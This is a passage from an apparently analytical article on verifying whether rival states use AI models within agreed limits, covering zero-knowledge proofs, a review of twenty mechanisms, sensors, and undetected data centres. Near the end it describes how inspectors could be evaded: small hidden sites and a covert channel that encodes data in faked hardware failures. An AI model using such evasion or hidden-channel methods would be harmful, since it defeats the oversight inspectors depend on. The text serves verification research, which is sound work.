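Nobody has yet shown that such a case could withstand a determined state, and Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security. Estimates of how long the work would take vary widely. In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggested that one version could take less than two years to design and test, and could then go onto existing chips. Ansari puts signed certificates for individual answers in a category that needs roughly five to ten years of research.

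### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for a sealed facility. The operator would produce a mathematical proof that a particular model had turned a hidden request into a particular answer. The inspectors could check the proof quickly without seeing the request or the model's weights.

Producing the proof is very slow. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), proving a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters takes close to 15 minutes. A leading system for proving whole generated answers processes 86 to 174 tokens a minute. By comparison, Cankaya and colleagues assume that one busy AI chip generates about 2,000 tokens a second.

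Newer prototypes are faster but leave out important parts of the problem. *Sable* (2026) reports that a proof for the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B took about 92 seconds on one Nvidia card for an input of roughly 4,000 tokens, after a one-time setup of about 24 minutes. But it doesn't yet have the zero-knowledge mode that would keep the request secret. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof into layers so that several processors can share the work. Its complete measurements cover only very small models, and it projects about two minutes for a model the size of GPT-2, from 2019.

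Sampling would make the computation manageable, since the operator would have to produce proofs only for the requests that inspectors picked. Cankaya calculates that a fleet of 200,000 chips, answering 17 billion requests a day with a 13-billion-parameter model, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day if the operator set aside 100 of the chips for them. If none of a day's proofs failed, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules.

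That is impressive for 0.05% of the fleet, but 0.028% of 17 billion requests a day is still almost five million. The proofs would also have to cover the output of an agreed classifier, because proving that a model gave an answer doesn't prove that the question was allowed. The classifier is also a model, so proving its output would require more computation.

### Ansari's review of twenty mechanisms

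Ansari's 2026 review suggests that the industry is much better prepared to manage its customers than to convince a rival state. He rated the readiness of twenty mechanisms on a four-point scale, relying mainly on documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS. Fifteen mechanisms received the top rating, "currently deployable", because at least one major provider already offers a product they could be built on. Those fifteen include counting tokens, identifying accounts, filtering answers and suspending customers.

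The rating doesn't mean the mechanism would satisfy an inspector. For example, reports on what models can do get a top rating because providers already publish them, but readers have to trust the provider to report honestly. The technologies designed to replace that trust were less ready. Ansari expected attestation of a model's answers to take two or three years and placed zero-knowledge proofs in the same five-to-ten-year category as signed certificates.

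He then rated each mechanism against developers, organisations running a model, users and people who retrain a model, each at three levels of capability. He rated none as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system itself, and only attestation, cryptographic signatures on an agent's tool calls, and rate limits as partly protective. That rating seems generous for rate limits, since a state that runs its own model can set its own limits.

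A second person independently rated the readiness of seven randomly chosen mechanisms, agreeing with Ansari on five and rating the other two one step more strictly. This gives a weighted kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The figure drops to 0.53 if all disagreements count equally, and seven cases are too few for either figure to be precise. The second rater checked only readiness, so the finding about states depends on Ansari's judgement alone.

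Ansari makes a strong case that existing commercial products can't verify what a hostile state does, but he doesn't rule out a system built for that purpose. He rated zero-knowledge proofs inadequate against a state because no provider offers them, which is a reason not to rely on them today but little evidence of what a working version could do. His list also omits network taps and repeating the work in a guarded facility.

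### Could it work between rival states?

Baker and colleagues are optimistic because states wouldn't have to depend on any one technology. Their six layers of verification are security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They found a plausible way to deal with every problem they identified, but they expect that states could evade the technical layers until much more research is done. The layers that rely on people need less preparation.

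Researchers have started to test some of the sensors. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) recorded the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip, including periods when the researchers hid training inside work declared as ordinary service. Measuring current might help expose a false description of the type of work, but it wouldn't distinguish a question about defending a power grid from one about attacking it.

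Cankaya argues that the system doesn't have to be perfect to deter states from cheating, because inspectors need to catch a state only once. Much of the equipment already exists. Germany's main stock exchange, for instance, uses 60 network devices to record trading traffic. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration version of their tap in a few months.

The plan assumes that inspectors know about every relevant data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think inspectors could control known centres, by cutting the power if necessary, but are much less confident about finding the others. They cite Epoch AI, which has located only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips in identified facilities and traced 15.7 million to particular companies. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a government with spies and legal powers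 should do better. Even so, hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

Smaller hidden sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. At 24 chips per copy, a site just below that size could run about 400 copies of Moonshot's K3.1 Pro. An army that needs only one copy could run it in an ordinary server room, where nobody would have installed a tap.

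A monitored data centre can still leak information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator with 200,000 chips could send out about 1,000 hidden bits a day by faking ordinary hardware failures and encoding the data in where answers break off. Almost any useful result would be much larger than that, but they warn that an operator could do hidden work inside the data centre and send out only a very short result. A target's coordinates, accurate to ten metres, take about 42 bits, so an operator could send more than 20 targets a day this way. Inspectors could look for suspicious failures or for computing time that the declared work doesn't explain, but choosing 20 targets might take very little computing time.
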